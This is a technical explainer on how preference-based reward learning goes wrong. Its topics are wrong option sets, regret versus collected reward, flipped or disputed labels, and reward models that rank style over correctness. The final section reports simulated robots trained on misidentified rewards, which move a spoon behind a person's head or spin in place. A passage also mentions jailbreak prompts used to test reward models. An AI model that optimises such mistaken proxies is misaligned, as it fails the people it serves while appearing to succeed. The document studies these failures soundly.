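| Learner's list | The person had the best option | The person did not have it |
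|---|---|---|
| Omits some real options | The true reward still explains the choice | Impossible, because the learner's list includes the best option |
| Adds options the person lacked | The true reward still explains the choice | The choice looks poor, but better than the person's other options |
| Omits some and adds others | The true reward still explains the choice | The choice can look like the worst on the list |

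They left out cases in which the best option is missing from the learner's list. If the person takes that option, the learner observes a choice it had treated as impossible, so it can detect its mistake and fall back on safe behaviour.

Errors in the middle column are fairly harmless. If the person always picks the best option available, and the best option overall is on both lists, the true reward predicts exactly the choices the learner sees. The learner may become too confident or not confident enough, but these choices can't rule out the true reward. With errors in the last column, the true reward predicts that the person would have picked something else, so the learner favours rewards under which the actual choice was best.

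Freedman, Shah and Dragan tested this with simulated people crossing 20-by-20 grids to reach a goal. Each square held some amount of lava, and the robot had to learn how much the person liked or disliked lava and each extra step. The person chose the best path from their list of paths, and the robot interpreted that choice using either the right list or a wrong one. The researchers compared how certain the robot was with each list and how well its planned paths served the person, averaging the second measure over four grids.

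Wrong lists generally affected the robot's certainty more than the quality of its paths. When the person had the best option, a list that was too short and one that was too long had mirror-image effects. Swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one error into the other, and an error that did harm before the swap helped after it. The largest losses came when the robot's list left out real options and added better ones that the person never had.

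A constructed example shows how such a list can reverse both preferences. Four paths lead to the same goal, but only the ridge and the canyon are open to the person. The person dislikes both lava and long walks, with true weights of −1 per unit of lava and −0.1 per step.

| Path | Steps | Lava | True reward, leaving out the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 20 | 10 | −12.0 |
| Canyon | 14 | 18 | −19.4 |
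| Bridge | 12 | 8 | −9.2 |
| Shore | 18 | 1 | −2.8 |

The person takes the ridge. Suppose the learner starts by treating all weights between −1 and 1 as equally likely and assumes that the person picked the best path on its list. Its conclusions then depend on which paths are on that list.

| Learner's list | Dislikes both | Likes steps, dislikes lava | Dislikes steps, likes lava | Likes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
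| Ridge, canyon (correct) | 31% | 50% | 0% | 19% |
| Ridge, canyon, bridge | 0% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Ridge, bridge, shore | 0% | 9% | 10% | 81% |

With the correct list, the learner can't be sure of either preference, but it doesn't rule out the truth. Adding the bridge makes the learner certain that the person likes long walks, since the bridge is shorter and has less lava. The canyon is still some evidence that the person avoids lava. If the learner leaves out the canyon and adds the shore, it loses that evidence. The ridge is now the longest path on the list and has the most lava, so the learner probably concludes that the person likes both.

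If the learner allows for random mistakes, it may at first treat the choice as a mistake. Each further trip along the ridge makes that explanation less likely and the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Asking the person which paths were open could immediately correct the learner's list of available paths.

### Reward collected and the quality of decisions

A learner with an accurate model of what a person saw and which options they had can still be wrong about what the person was judging. This is a particular risk when people compare short clips of behaviour, because much of what makes an action good may happen after the clip ends. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models this person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

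The usual method assumes that people compare two clips by their partial return, the total reward collected within each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people pay more attention to how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip's actions fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the formula is

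regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end)),

where V is the most reward someone could still collect from a given point. The best possible actions have a regret of 0.

In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. Suppose the scrape has a reward of −2 and the crash would have a reward of −10.

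| Clip | Reward collected | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual assumption, people should prefer the clip of the car driving towards the wall 88% of the time, but people who judge decisions will almost always prefer the clip in which it scrapes the wall and escapes. A learner that makes the usual assumption will therefore infer that scraping the wall earned more reward than driving towards it, the reverse of the true order. More comparisons of this pair would reinforce the error.

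The two measures disagree about a pair when the clip that collected less reward improved the car's prospects by enough to outweigh the difference. Here the escape collected 2 less, but its prospects improved by 2 while the other car's worsened by 10. The difference in prospects is 12 in the escape's favour, so it comes out ahead by 10. The two measures always agree if both clips start in the same place and run until the task ends, and actions have predictable results.

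Knox and colleagues tested which measure people use by having them compare clips from a delivery game. The researchers knew the true reward because they had first taught participants the rules, with rewards given as amounts of money. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves had a small cost. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

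Regret predicted these answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer people gave, so neither measure predicts individual answers well. But among pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people tended to favour the clip in which the vehicle's prospects improved more. This is better evidence that they were judging more than the reward inside the clip.

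The wrong assumption didn't always ruin the learned behaviour. With about 180 comparisons or more, learners using either measure reached near-optimal behaviour. With fewer, the learner using regret did so more often. This suggests that more feedback can help despite the mismatch, but Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return learner, which did worse than moving at random without them.

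### When collected reward leaves the goal ambiguous

Comparing clips by the total reward collected in each can fail to determine a goal, even when people answer exactly as the learner assumes. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a destination quickly, so each step has a reward of −1 until it arrives. Adding 2 to the reward of every step makes each step worth +1, and the best policy becomes avoiding the destination forever. If all clips are three steps long, both totals in every comparison rise by 6 and the difference between them stays the same. The learner therefore can't tell the two rewards apart, and more clips of the same length won't help.

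A bonus for every step favours longer journeys, unlike a constant added to every outcome. Developers often avoid this problem by making every task last a fixed number of steps. Knox and colleagues show that comparisons based on regret also avoid it, because changing which policy is best also changes which clips have zero regret. They prove that a learner with unlimited comparisons covering every possible pair of clips could identify all the best policies if people judged by regret.

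Preferences are also ambiguous when chance affects the outcome, because people may be judging either the result or the decision. A gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10 is worth taking if declining pays 0, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A person who always prefers the larger payoff ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, so these comparisons don't show whether to gamble. If people judge the decision instead, they prefer either result of the gamble to declining when the prize is 11, and prefer declining to either result when it is 9.

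Regret is only useful if people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in fields they know little about. A learner that assumes people judge by regret can also go wrong if they judge by results instead. If someone prefers a clip in which a person wins the lottery, the learner may infer that buying the ticket was a good decision.

### Changing how people answer

Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the learner's assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with versions of the delivery game. They tried to change how people compared clips without changing what people wanted. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. In others, they trained people to calculate one of these measures, or changed the question from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?"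 To encourage people to judge collected reward, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

| Intervention | Intended measure | Did answers shift towards it? | Learned reward compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the measure | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Display the measure | Regret | Yes | Better |
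| Train people | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Train people | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Train people, then use a different game | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Train people, then use a different game | Regret | No | Better |
| Change the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

Displaying the measure shows that people can adapt their answers, but developers can't display it in practice because they would already need to know the true reward. Training and rewording don't require that knowledge. However, the evidence for them comes from only 9 or 10 people in each condition, and the learned rewards were compared by reading performance curves rather than with a statistical test.

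Regret training may have failed to transfer because participants were tired. They had to learn a demanding calculation and then a new game, and they reported more trouble concentrating than people trained to add up rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that untrained people already tended to judge by regret, which left less room for improvement.

Changing the question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with". They wanted people to judge each path by the reward collected and the change in the vehicle's prospects, including any change due to luck. The answers didn't shift significantly towards that measure, but they shifted significantly towards regret, which leaves luck out.

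Most language model training compares single answers, so these measures usually give the same result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice of measure to matter more when people judge long sequences of actions.

Training people to judge by partial return in the original game produced the one clear setback. Their answers fitted the learner's assumption much better, but the learned reward was worse than without training. The researchers think this happened because partial return leaves the goal ambiguous.

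## Flipped labels and annotators who disagree

When the learner misread people in the cases above, it usually had an accurate record of what they chose. But the record can also be wrong. An annotator (the person who compares the answers) may lose concentration and click the wrong answer, or someone with access to the stored labels may swap them on purpose.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability p, and each label has a probability ε of flipping before the learner sees it. A label favours A if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped:

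p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting a half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flips therefore multiply A's lead by 1 − 2ε. The lead shrinks while ε is below 50%, disappears at 50% and changes sign above it. The table shows this for a true preference rate of 80%. The last column is the number of labels needed for the observed rate to differ from 50% by two standard errors.

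| Flip rate | Labels that favour A | Learned margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 11 |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | 44 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 | 278 |

Below 50%, more labels make up for the flips. Above 50%, they only make the learner more certain of the wrong order.

This calculation assumes many labels for each pair. Networks usually see one label per pair and have to generalise, so even a moderate flip rate can do lasting damage. In experiments with simulated labelling errors, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that more preference data seemed to worsen the results. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the kind of behaviour in the training data (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from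 it on the behaviour that arose when a system optimised a reward (0.164 against 0.130).

### Why a low average flip rate is no protection

Suppose that 60% of the labels are flipped in a class of comparisons that makes up 15% of a dataset, and 1% are flipped everywhere else. Only about 10% of all labels are flipped (0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 1%), but a learner that can recognise the class learns the preferences in it backwards. Such a class could arise wherever annotators usually pick a fluent wrong answer over a correct one, an error that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as common in preference data.

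A more capable learner is at greater risk here. A learner too simple to recognise the class would apply the same rule everywhere, and it would learn that rule the right way round because 90% of the labels are correct.

Testing on held-out labels from the same annotators can lead a developer to choose a model that has the class backwards. If the better answer is always the one people truly prefer, that model agrees with 93% of the labels, while a model that is right everywhere agrees with only 90%.

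Methods that filter out suspicious labels have the same weakness. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select data for one another, treating pairs with a small loss as probably correct. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the share of the data whose labels fit worst with those of similar answers. Both methods make sense when most labels are correct, but in a class where 60% are flipped, these filters would tend to discard the correct ones. Pan and colleagues tested their method with flip rates of up to 20%. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that errors tied to features of the examples are much harder to identify and filter than uniform ones.

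### How often real labels are wrong

Estimates of label error depend on what researchers count as the correct label. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reported mistake rates of 5% to 10%. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but did significant harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

For language models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had people relabel a set of comparisons whose answers others had already carefully verified. People working without AI tools matched the verified label on 81% of the uncontroversial comparisons and 76% of the potentially controversial ones. With help from language models and similar examples, the figures rose to 93% and 84%.

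Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were errors. The method scores answers one at a time, but an answer can lose its comparison and still be better than most others. This may partly explain the high figures for HH-RLHF and SHP, which consist of comparisons rather than ratings.

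Labels from AI systems can be poor too. *TREND* gives an error rate of up to 40% for labels from models that judge images or video.

Agreement between annotators can't show whether a dataset's flip rate is above or below 50%. If two annotators always have the same true preference and each label flips independently with probability ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Flip rates of 15% and 85% both produce about 75% agreement.

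### Estimating the flip rate of each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* tries to correct label flips whose probability depends on the example. Its method assumes that the annotator first forms a preference that follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that something unrelated to that preference, such as a distraction, may then flip the label. A logistic formula estimates each pair's flip rate from the lengths of the answers, how improbable they are under the language model, and the size of the margin between them.

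The new method multiplies the strength of DPO's usual push on each pair by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. With p = 0.8, the factor is 0.62 at a flip rate of 25%, 0 at 50% and −0.36 at 60%. A negative factor means training moves the model towards the answer the label rejects.

The method can't determine the right flip rate from the labels alone. An 80% preference for A with 25% of labels flipped means that 65% of the labels favor A, and so does a 20% preference for A with 75% flipped. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between a person's preferences and their planner, which the flip rate replaces here.

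The method uses the language model to work out which labels are flipped. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so the researchers first fit the flip formula to what the model has learned early in training, then alternate between updating the model and the formula. With 20% of labels flipped, skipping this first step reduced accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%. The approach depends on the early patterns being right, which is doubtful for a class of examples whose labels are mostly wrong.

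The researchers tested the method on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, after flipping some of the labels themselves. They generated a random rule that scored each pair by its features, then flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. The results below are for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on HH_Golden, with unflipped test labels.

| Share of training pairs flipped | Accuracy of ordinary DPO | Accuracy of the new method |
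|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

The DPO column looks like a partial reversal. A model that learned the flipped class perfectly backwards and everything else correctly would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% in the last four rows. If it had instead learned nothing about the flipped class, it would score about 80% in the last row. The actual score there is 58.6%, which is hard to explain unless the model got most of the flipped class wrong, though this is an inference from the totals.

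On UltraFeedback, where the better answer is less obvious, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's score from 68.2% to 51.9% and the new method's from 73.1% to 70.8%. One rival method, which assumes the same flip rate for every pair, fell to 47.7%. That is below chance, but it is weak evidence of a reversal because the test set had only about 1,400 pairs. With a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 40% flips, DPO scored 65.0% and the new method 78.9%.

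The tests suited the method because the added flips followed the kind of rule its formula can represent. The researchers made the task harder by letting the formula use only the lengths of the answers. Without added flips, the gain was much smaller, and on UltraFeedback the model's answers did about as well as ordinary DPO's. How well the method would correct a class of real human errors is still unknown.

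### When the labels are right but people differ

A dataset without a single mistake can still lead a learner to the wrong order, depending on what the order is supposed to represent. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A by 2 units and one third prefer B by 5. On average, B is better:

⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 5 = −0.33

But when the dataset pools everyone's choices, the share that favours A is

⅔ × σ(2) + ⅓ × σ(−5) = 59%

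A learner that assumes everyone has the same preferences gives A a margin of +0.36. More data won't change this, and neither would stronger feelings in the minority. Even if the minority preferred B by 50 units, A would still win 59% of comparisons, because each comparison counts as one vote however much the person cares.

This is a reversal only if the learner is meant to maximise average utility. If it is meant to do what most people prefer, putting A first is correct.

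There is a good case for following the majority instead of averaging preferences. A reward gap of 5 in the Bradley–Terry model means only that someone picks B 99.3% of the time. They may care a great deal, or they may care a little and choose very consistently, since choices reveal only the product of rationality and reward. Averaging treats these two people alike. It also lets a few people with extreme preferences overrule everyone else. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) warns that this could be quite dangerous. And if people report the strength of their own preferences, averaging rewards those who exaggerate, while nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two options.

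Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a case that favours the average. A company trains a chatbot that helps students apply to college, using feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Most users avoid a small annoyance, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi defends the average more formally. If individuals and society both choose rationally under uncertainty, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two options whenever all individuals are, then society must maximise the sum of individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't explain how to measure those utilities on a common scale.

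### What a learner does with pooled comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the learner, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry learner ranks options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

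The proof is short if we ignore a technical term that keeps the scores finite. At the minimum of the loss, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the options by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

With more than two options, the Borda ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 to 40. But B gets 40% of the votes against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70%, while A averages 60%. The learner therefore ranks B above A. Without the comparisons with C, it would rank A above B, so an answer that nobody puts first can reverse the order of the other two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that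 common ways of training on human feedback have this flaw.

Annotators can exploit the rule. If the 60% who like A claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The Borda ranking matches the average ranking under some conditions. Roughly, it is enough for people's deviations from the average to be independent and follow the same distribution for every option. But no method can recover the average ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' setting, each person always picks the option they prefer, however small the preference. If the minority in the first example preferred B by 1 unit instead of 5, A would still get two thirds of the choices, but the average gap would be +1 instead of −0.33.

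Researchers tested the effect of hidden context on the HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the learner isn't told which criterion they used. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52% for a reward model trained on the helpfulness data, 4% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both.

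To detect such conflicts, they proposed learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Ranking answers by the low end of this range penalises those that some annotators would strongly dislike. In the best version, this cut that rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the usual central score was worse than standard training, at 31% to 32%.

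### Counting only the direction of each choice

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a different loss that recovers the average ranking under an extra assumption. The paper first shows how the standard loss distorts the average when utilities are a weighted sum of an answer's features and the features of the pairs are normally distributed. Each person's weights then count in proportion to how unpredictable their choices are, measured by σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) averaged over the pairs, where g is the difference between the person's utilities for the two answers. The value of σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) is 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Standard training therefore gives the least influence to people who feel most strongly or know most about the subject.

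The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with a count of the comparisons that the learner orders differently from the label. Every error counts equally, whether the margin is small or large. The count doesn't change until a margin crosses zero, so it can't guide gradual training. In practice, the method uses a smooth curve that gets steeper as training goes on.

The method assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. If answers A and B have the same average utility, the vote splits evenly. If A's average is higher, A gets more than half the votes. Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so a learner that follows the majority on each pair also follows the average.

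A small example that Aouad and colleagues use shows how standard training can fail even then. Suppose answers differ in detail and humour. Half the users give detail a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1, and the other half give them 0 and 1, so the average weights are 1 and 0. The first group counts for less in standard training because its preferences are stronger. If the differences in detail and humour are independent and normal with a variance of 1, standard training gives humour about 23% of the weight of detail. It then gets about 7% of pairs backwards, those where one answer is slightly more detailed and the other is much funnier. The sign estimator correctly gives humour no weight.

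The example with two thirds and one third violates the assumption. The average gap is −0.33, so the larger group is 2.33 above it and the smaller group is 4.67 below it, and nobody is equally far on the other side to balance either group. A gets 59% of the votes, so the sign estimator ranks A first, as standard training does. The estimator would also fail on the two-group case that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem, in which at least 70% of people slightly prefer one option and the rest strongly prefer the other.

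Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, given a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The model gave the probability that this person would prefer one answer over another for about 44,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Aouad and colleagues fitted a set of weights to each simulated person and treated the average of those weights as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, standard training disagreed with the true average on 11.6% of pairs and the sign estimator on 8.2%. The angle between the learned and true weights was 63° with standard training and about 41° with the sign estimator. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, the disagreement rates rose to 18.2% and 11.2%.

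These people's preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can help even when that assumption doesn't hold exactly. It did not remove every reversal, and halving its guaranteed error bound takes about eight times as much data. According to a summary of the 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator*, the method also predicted preferences better than standard training did on real human feedback.

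### Collecting data that would reveal a reversal

Asking several people about each pair averages out random mistakes, but only if the flip rate is below 50%. The majority of five labels is right 76% of the time if each label has a 65% chance of being right, but only 39% of the time if each has a 44% chance, so repetition makes the reversal worse. Repeated labels also show where people are divided, which matters because reward models correlate only weakly with user preferences in those cases, as *Beyond the Binary* (2024) found. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several labels per pair and trains on the share of votes that each answer received.

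Comparisons with known answers can reveal which side of 50% the flip rate is on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch changes in how annotators judge. In the earlier example, an audit of the whole dataset would find about 10% errors and raise no alarm, while 100 checks within the affected class would find about 60. Once the flip rate is known, the learner can undo it by calculating

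p = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With p′ = 0.44 and ε = 0.6, this gives the true rate of 0.8. It fails only when the flip rate is exactly 50%, because the labels then contain no information, but it needs a lot of data when the rate is close to 50%. The known answers must also be more reliable than the labels they are used to check, and Skywork's 81% shows that another person's opinion may not be more reliable.

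Recording who gave each label helps separate mistakes from disagreement. A pool in which 59% of labels favour A could come from people with different tastes, or from people who all prefer A but often mislabel. In both cases, two different people agree 52% of the time. But if the same person labels the same pair twice, and doesn't just remember their first answer, they agree with themselves 86% of the time in the two-group example and only 52% of the time if the cause is random mistakes.

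Knowing which annotator made each choice also lets a learner estimate each group's preferences separately and then average them, if it assumes that the groups choose equally reliably. According to *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*, modelling the differences between annotators helps more when there are more annotators and their preferences vary more. Strong preferences are still hard to measure from choices. A group that prefers B by 5 units picks A about once in 150 comparisons, so 100 comparisons may include no choice of A, a result that a gap of 10 units would explain just as well.

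A direct remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that two-way labels discard ties and judgements such as "slightly better". Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for preferences among three answers instead of two. Response times may also help, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that, under a standard model of how people reach decisions, response times and choices together are enough to identify the average preference of an anonymous group.

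*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that graded labels can be wrong by varying degrees, whereas a two-way label can only be flipped. *SoliReward* (2025) cites a video dataset in which annotators rating clips on a multi-level scale agreed little more than they would by chance, while yes-or-no checklists in another project produced about 89% agreement. But forcing people to choose between two videos they like equally also adds noise, so two-way questions should at least include a tie option.

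## Reward models that do worse than chance on some comparisons

A reward model can learn to rank a class of pairs backwards even when its training labels are correct and the labelers agree. This happens when a cue such as length, formatting or a confident tone is more common in the better answers in the training data but in the worse answers in some later comparisons. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 0.02 for each extra word. A wrong answer 80 words longer than the correct one gains 1.6 points for length and wins by 0.6, so the model predicts that only 35% of people would choose the correct answer. A wrong answer wins whenever it is more than 50 words longer than the correct one. The model still does well on any test in which correct answers are usually longer, because a correct answer with 80 extra words wins by 2.6 points.

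A weak link between length and quality in the training data can be enough to make a reward model favor longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research on open preference datasets in which people preferred the longer answer in only 56% to 63% of pairs. Reward models trained on such data produced rewards that correlated strongly with length.

A hypothetical example shows how a learner can come to rely entirely on a weak correlation. Suppose the longer answer is better in 63% of training pairs, and the learner can tell from the content which answer is better 60% of the time. When length and content point to different answers, length is right about 53% of the time (0.63 × 0.40 against 0.37 × 0.60). The learner therefore does best by always choosing the longer answer. It gets 63% of all pairs right but every pair in which the shorter answer is better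 wrong, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce this strategy.

The reversal disappears if the learner can judge content correctly 70% of the time, because it then does best by ignoring length. It also disappears if longer answers are better in only half of the training pairs, because length then carries no information. Larger models and training data balanced for length could therefore both help in principle.

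### Crossing content with style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that separates correctness from style. It has more than 1,300 prompts covering chat, maths, code and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. In chat, the worse answer contains a factual error inserted by a language model. In maths and code, the same model wrote both answers, and the researchers checked them against known solutions or by running the code. The safety prompts test whether a reward model favours a refusal when a request is harmful, and a helpful answer when a request sounds alarming but is harmless.

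Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "Normal" ones, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Hard" ones.

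In one example, a correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one says it illustrates entanglement. A reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The most accurate overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal pairs and 46.6% on Hard pairs. The Hard score is an average of very different results, although it is close to what guessing would produce.

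| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Maths | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

The maths result can't be bad luck, because 28.4% is about ten standard errors below chance even if the three Hard pairs for each of the 529 prompts count as a single observation. The pattern also fits the constructed example. A refusal is easy to tell from an answer, so content decides which response scores higher in the safety pairs, while an error in a proof or a program is hard to spot. In chat, the model usually scored the correct answer higher when styles matched, but the difference in style was much larger, with short answers averaging 40 tokens and detailed ones 350 to 490.

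If the model's scores depended only on style, its Easy and Hard accuracies would add up to 100%. In maths they add up to 116%, so correctness does raise an answer's score, but style usually outweighs it.

Whether preferring the rejected answer in a Hard pair is really backwards depends on how much correctness should count. Someone might reasonably prefer a long, informative answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence. That defence is weaker in maths and code, where the rejected answer fails at the task.

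The training data can make a large difference. Liu and colleagues compared four 13-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| StackExchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

The Chatbot Arena model preferred a short refusal to a more elaborate harmful answer only 8% of the time. A model trained on HH-RLHF with DPO showed the opposite bias in maths, where it favoured plain answers and scored 64.7% on Hard pairs and 38.0% on Easy ones.

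### Scores in 2026

Ordinary training still produces reward models that score below 50% on Hard pairs. Wang and colleagues trained one from Google's open language model Gemma 2 9B on a widely used preference dataset. Over five runs, it averaged 87.6% on Easy pairs and 42.4% on Hard ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *DynaCF* a Hard accuracy of 41.3% for a reward model trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and 49.8% for one trained from Qwen3-8B.

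Selecting data more carefully appears to work better. Wang and colleagues describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which learned from 26 million curated pairs, as state of the art on RM-Bench at resisting length and formatting cues. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), the version built on Llama-3.1-8B was also then at the top of the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, another recent benchmark.

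A high rank on one benchmark doesn't rule out a reversal elsewhere. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), the same Llama-based model and a smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 model each ranked only 28.4% of pairs correctly on questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The answers labeled better came from the dataset, and those labeled worse came from two older language models. A program labeled a model's answer worse if it didn't resemble the reference answers closely enough, so some of those answers may be true but worded differently. The score is a strong reason to check those pairs, but it doesn't prove a reversal by itself.

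Cues can also inflate a benchmark score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that scores on the original RewardBench are close to the maximum, but that in the benchmark's maths questions the preferred answer often puts the result in a box while the rejected one puts it after a heading. A reward model can get such pairs right without checking the maths.

### Robots that learned the wrong cue

People can disagree about which written answer is better. An earlier study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by Jeremy Tien and colleagues, avoided this problem by using simulated robots with a known reward. The researchers used that reward to label pairs of robot movements, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained a new robot to maximise the learned reward.

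In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards, towards the face, brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward moving backwards instead of being close to the mouth. This ranks spoon positions correctly in front of the mouth but reverses the order behind it, where a spoon 20 cm past the mouth scores higher than one 5 cm past it. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

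| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing robot's behaviour higher than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. The test accuracies did not reveal this error, because the test pairs came from the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs.

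Tien and colleagues also removed distractor features, inputs with no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, these included the arm's joint speeds. High speeds had been weakly correlated with high rewards in training, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. In the feeding task, removing them didn't help, because the misleading cue was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed as an input.

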